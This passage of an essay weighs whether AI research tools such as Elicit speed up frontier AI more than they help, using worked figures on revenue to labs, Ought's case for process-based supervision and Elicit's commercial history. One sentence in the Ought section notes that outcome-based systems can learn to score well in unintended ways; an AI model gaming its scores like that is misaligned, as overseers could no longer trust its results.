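The bottom-left cell matches the founder's argument. In that cell, 90,000 people each avoid one more mistake than they would have with a rival's tool, and 10,000 newcomers to AI each avoid three. The tool therefore prevents about 90,000 mistakes per minute of speedup, compared with 15,000 for a tool with an ordinary design.

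But a founder can't count on staying in that cell. Suppose the better design also attracts another 50,000 people who would otherwise have used no AI. The speedup rises to 8 minutes and the mistakes avoided to 270,000. If the founder thinks a minute of speedup is as bad as 50,000 mistakes, the tool was worth building before these people arrived, because it avoided 120,000 mistakes and its speedup was only as bad as 67,000. With them, the speedup is as bad as about 400,000 mistakes, which is more than the tool avoids.

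A founder who thinks speeding up frontier AI by a minute is as bad as 10,000 mistakes would welcome new customers. But that founder doesn't need the design argument, since even an ordinary tool would be worth building. The more harm a founder sees in each minute, the more the design argument depends on winning customers from rivals rather than finding new ones.

The argument works best when customers would spend a fixed budget on AI anyway. Suppose a drug company will spend $1 million on AI research tools this year, whichever ones it chooses. If the founder's tool passes 30% of its price to the labs and a rival passes on 25%, d is 0.83. If the alternative is a lab's own product, the lab would have received the whole price, so d is 3.3 and the founder's tool reduces the labs' revenue.

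The design also mustn't use much more AI than its rivals. A tool that checks its own work might spend 50% more on API calls per user, which would make d only 0.67 even if every user would otherwise have used a rival. Sending the tool's simpler steps to cheaper models could eliminate the extra spending.

It also helps if buyers don't notice the improvement until after they buy the product. A warning about badly designed studies, for example, could prevent mistakes without attracting many new users, so the company would be paying for the feature without much hope of extra sales.

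### Ought's case for Elicit

The nonprofit lab Ought made a more ambitious version of the argument for Elicit, its AI research assistant. In 2022, when about 1,500 people a month used Elicit to review scientific literature, Ought said it wanted to change how people build AI as well as how they do research.

Elicit was meant to be *process-based*, dividing each task into steps people can understand and supervise. To assess a drug trial, for example, such a system might find the passage about the placebo, decide whether patients knew who had received it, and show both results. An *outcome-based* system learns from the scores its final answers get, so it can learn to score well in ways nobody intended. Ought thought that both designs, especially the outcome-based one, become hard to abandon once people depend on them, and that promoting process-based systems early was therefore important.

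The idea was not new. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the longer essay behind the plan, gives most of the credit for anything original to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Others could have built on the same idea, so Ought could mainly contribute by building a working product sooner than they would have.

A commenter asked whether Elicit would speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. The commenter also thought the product would be fairly easy to copy, and suggested that Ought emphasize commercial success less.

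Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, replied that he expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, because it would lead to more and better thinking about such risks and move machine learning towards designs that are easier to align, even if it also helped capabilities somewhat. If Elicit were useful enough to speed up capabilities research a lot, he argued, it should be very useful for safety research too. Ought would also favour safety researchers, though he admitted it was "not doing" this very well yet. He would then be surprised if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with tools made for that purpose. He added that Ought was monitoring how people used Elicit and would change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

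The reply gives a good reason to expect benefits alongside the harm, but not to expect the benefits to be larger than the harm. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 36 months and the safety method it requires in 40. A tool that makes both kinds of research 1% faster brings the capability forward by 11 days and the safety method by 12. The safety method is still almost four months late, and legislators have 11 fewer days to prepare. A tool that left the pace of capabilities research unchanged would have to make safety research 11% faster to close the gap. Ought's plan to favour safety researchers therefore mattered more than the general claim that a useful tool helps everyone.

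Stuhlmüller didn't address the point about copying, but a rival copying Elicit's process-based design would have been a success for Ought. His reply also covered only what researchers would do with Elicit, not what Elicit would pay the labs.

### Elicit as a company

In September 2023 Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property, kept a stake, and said the change would let Elicit raise money and grow (Ought, 2023). Elicit said it had raised $9 million and had more than 200,000 monthly users, including researchers at OpenAI. It also announced that by February 2025 it had 400,000 monthly users and investors valued it at $100 million.

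Elicit's main business is now some distance from AI safety. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), taken from an update to its investors, identifies the best fit so far as health economics, which drug companies use to estimate whether a medicine is worth its price. Elicit has agreements with about 30% (roughly six) of the 20 largest drug companies. It concedes that this field isn't the most central to managing the arrival of advanced AI, and that part of the work is persuading authorities to pay for a drug. But it says it can't start with problems that have little revenue potential, and it plans to expand into policy and government later.

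This supports Stuhlmüller's expectation about capabilities, though not for the reason he stressed. Estimating a drug's value does little to help train a stronger model or to improve AI safety, apart from some help against biological risks. OpenAI's researchers may have used Elicit for capabilities work, but there seems to be no public evidence of how much it helped them.

Elicit's revenue, like Spellbook's, has probably become easier to replace as competitors have appeared. More than 1,000 scientists at the drug company GSK use Undermind, a rival research assistant. The publisher Elsevier offers a research workspace, described in *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI*. The AI lab Anthropic introduced its own product in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026), which analyses literature and records how it produced each result.

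Elicit both competes with frontier labs and pays them. Times Higher Education reports that Elicit uses versions of ChatGPT and Claude for different parts of the research process. A drug company that chose Claude Science over Elicit would pay Anthropic directly, so d could be close to or above one for such customers.

It is harder to say how much of the design is irreplaceable. In August 2026 Elicit tested its new research agent on advice about drug development. The agent raised 76.7% of the considerations Elicit was looking for, while Claude Opus 5 raised 68.8%. If customers would otherwise have used Claude, Elicit's contribution is 7.9 percentage points, or about a tenth of what its agent covers. That tenth could matter a great deal if it includes a flaw that would have ruined a trial.

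The gap is larger in search. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) found that Elicit retrieved 60.3% of the relevant biomedical papers in its first 50 results, against 40.3% for the best of four web search services. But the company designed the first test and ran both. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, Elicit's results have been more precise than those of full systematic searches but have missed more papers. The wiki identifies no overall best tool among those it covers.

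### Copying and persistence

Introducing a good feature can keep benefiting users after rivals copy it. Suppose a feature saves each user from one mistake a year, and rivals would otherwise have thought of it 18 months after the founder's product launched. The 90,000 users who came from rivals get it 18 months early, which prevents 135,000 mistakes. If the rivals copy it after six months and have a million users between them, those users get it a year early, which prevents another million mistakes. In this case, a founder who cares more about users than profit should want rivals to copy the feature.

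The gain still ends when rivals would have introduced the feature anyway. The design has a longer effect only if it influences what people build afterwards. Elicit hoped in 2023 that its example would teach users to demand transparency, show companies how to provide it, and lead the labs to support them.

There is little sign so far that this has changed how labs train their models. The April 2026 update describes models that improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, as one would expect if labs still trained mainly on outcomes. Elicit adds its process to models the labs have trained in their own way. Claude Science's record of how it produced each result resembles what Elicit wanted to encourage, but Anthropic may have added it simply because scientists need to reproduce their work.

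Elicit has kept part of its original design. In July 2026 it still described searching, screening and extracting evidence as separate steps, each validated individually, and it began offering them inside Claude and ChatGPT. One healthcare agency replaced its own search tool with Elicit's because the results were better. Offering the steps inside chatbots could spread the design to people who never visit Elicit's website, but it also makes the labs' chatbots more useful and so might bring the labs more subscribers. The product has become more autonomous, however. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes an agent that repeats research daily or weekly and updates the user's documents for review.

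ChatGPT's chat window is probably the best-known AI design to have lasted, and four years later it is still a standard way to use a model. But Google and Anthropic had built chatbots before ChatGPT came out, so the design would very likely have become common without OpenAI. How long a design lasts therefore doesn't show how much it depended on the company that released it first.

Better technology can also make a design obsolete. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of deep learning replacing earlier generations of automated translation tools. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) therefore recommends problems that more computing won't solve by default and that industry isn't already working hard on. For example, it suggests running experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers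 are hard to check.

### Making a useful tool arrive earlier

A product without a unique design can still do good if it arrives sooner than a rival product would have. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue this in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). (Cotton-Barratt was on the board that approved the sale of Elicit's intellectual property.) They recommend speeding up tools that help people foresee problems, reach agreements or counter particular dangers, and think around 30% of people working on existential risk should make this a focus now.

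Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to build most valuable applications soon after they become possible. Extra effort might bring the most profitable ones forward by only weeks or months, but it could bring tools that are harder to imagine or sell forward by many months or even years.

A few months could be enough to change which of two capabilities arrives first. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus is due in March, and a tool that stops laboratories from synthesising such viruses is due in May. Bringing the tool forward by three months would make it arrive in February, a month before the AI.

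The builder must then weigh getting the tool earlier against any speedup of frontier AI. If the screening tool speeds up frontier AI by 5.4 minutes, as the research tool does, the three months by which it arrives earlier are about 24,000 times as long. The benefit then outweighs the speedup if having the tool a month earlier is worth more than 1/24,000 as much as delaying all frontier AI by a month. The comparison is much closer for a tool that automates research, where the fraction is about 1/90 if the tool speeds up the frontier by a day. Forethought likewise expects negotiation tools to have very little effect on the pace of AI, and warns that research automation could have more.

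The three-month estimate may be too high, however. A funded project might only replace work that a company would have done anyway, or AI might soon make the same tool trivial to build. Forecasting and negotiation tools have obvious buyers, since companies want to predict their markets and get better terms in a merger. Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust and that builders can choose tools with few paying customers. Some of the tools could also do harm, for instance by helping a small group gain and keep power.

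A neglected tool brings back the tension between design and revenue, because without rivals almost all of its API spending is new. But a tool that few people will pay for also tends to have a small API bill. A tool that spends $1 million a year with a d of zero speeds up AI by 1.3 minutes, the same as one that spends $10 million with a d of 0.9. A neglected tool may also need donors to survive, since companies that depend on sales tend to move towards customers who can pay, as Elicit did.
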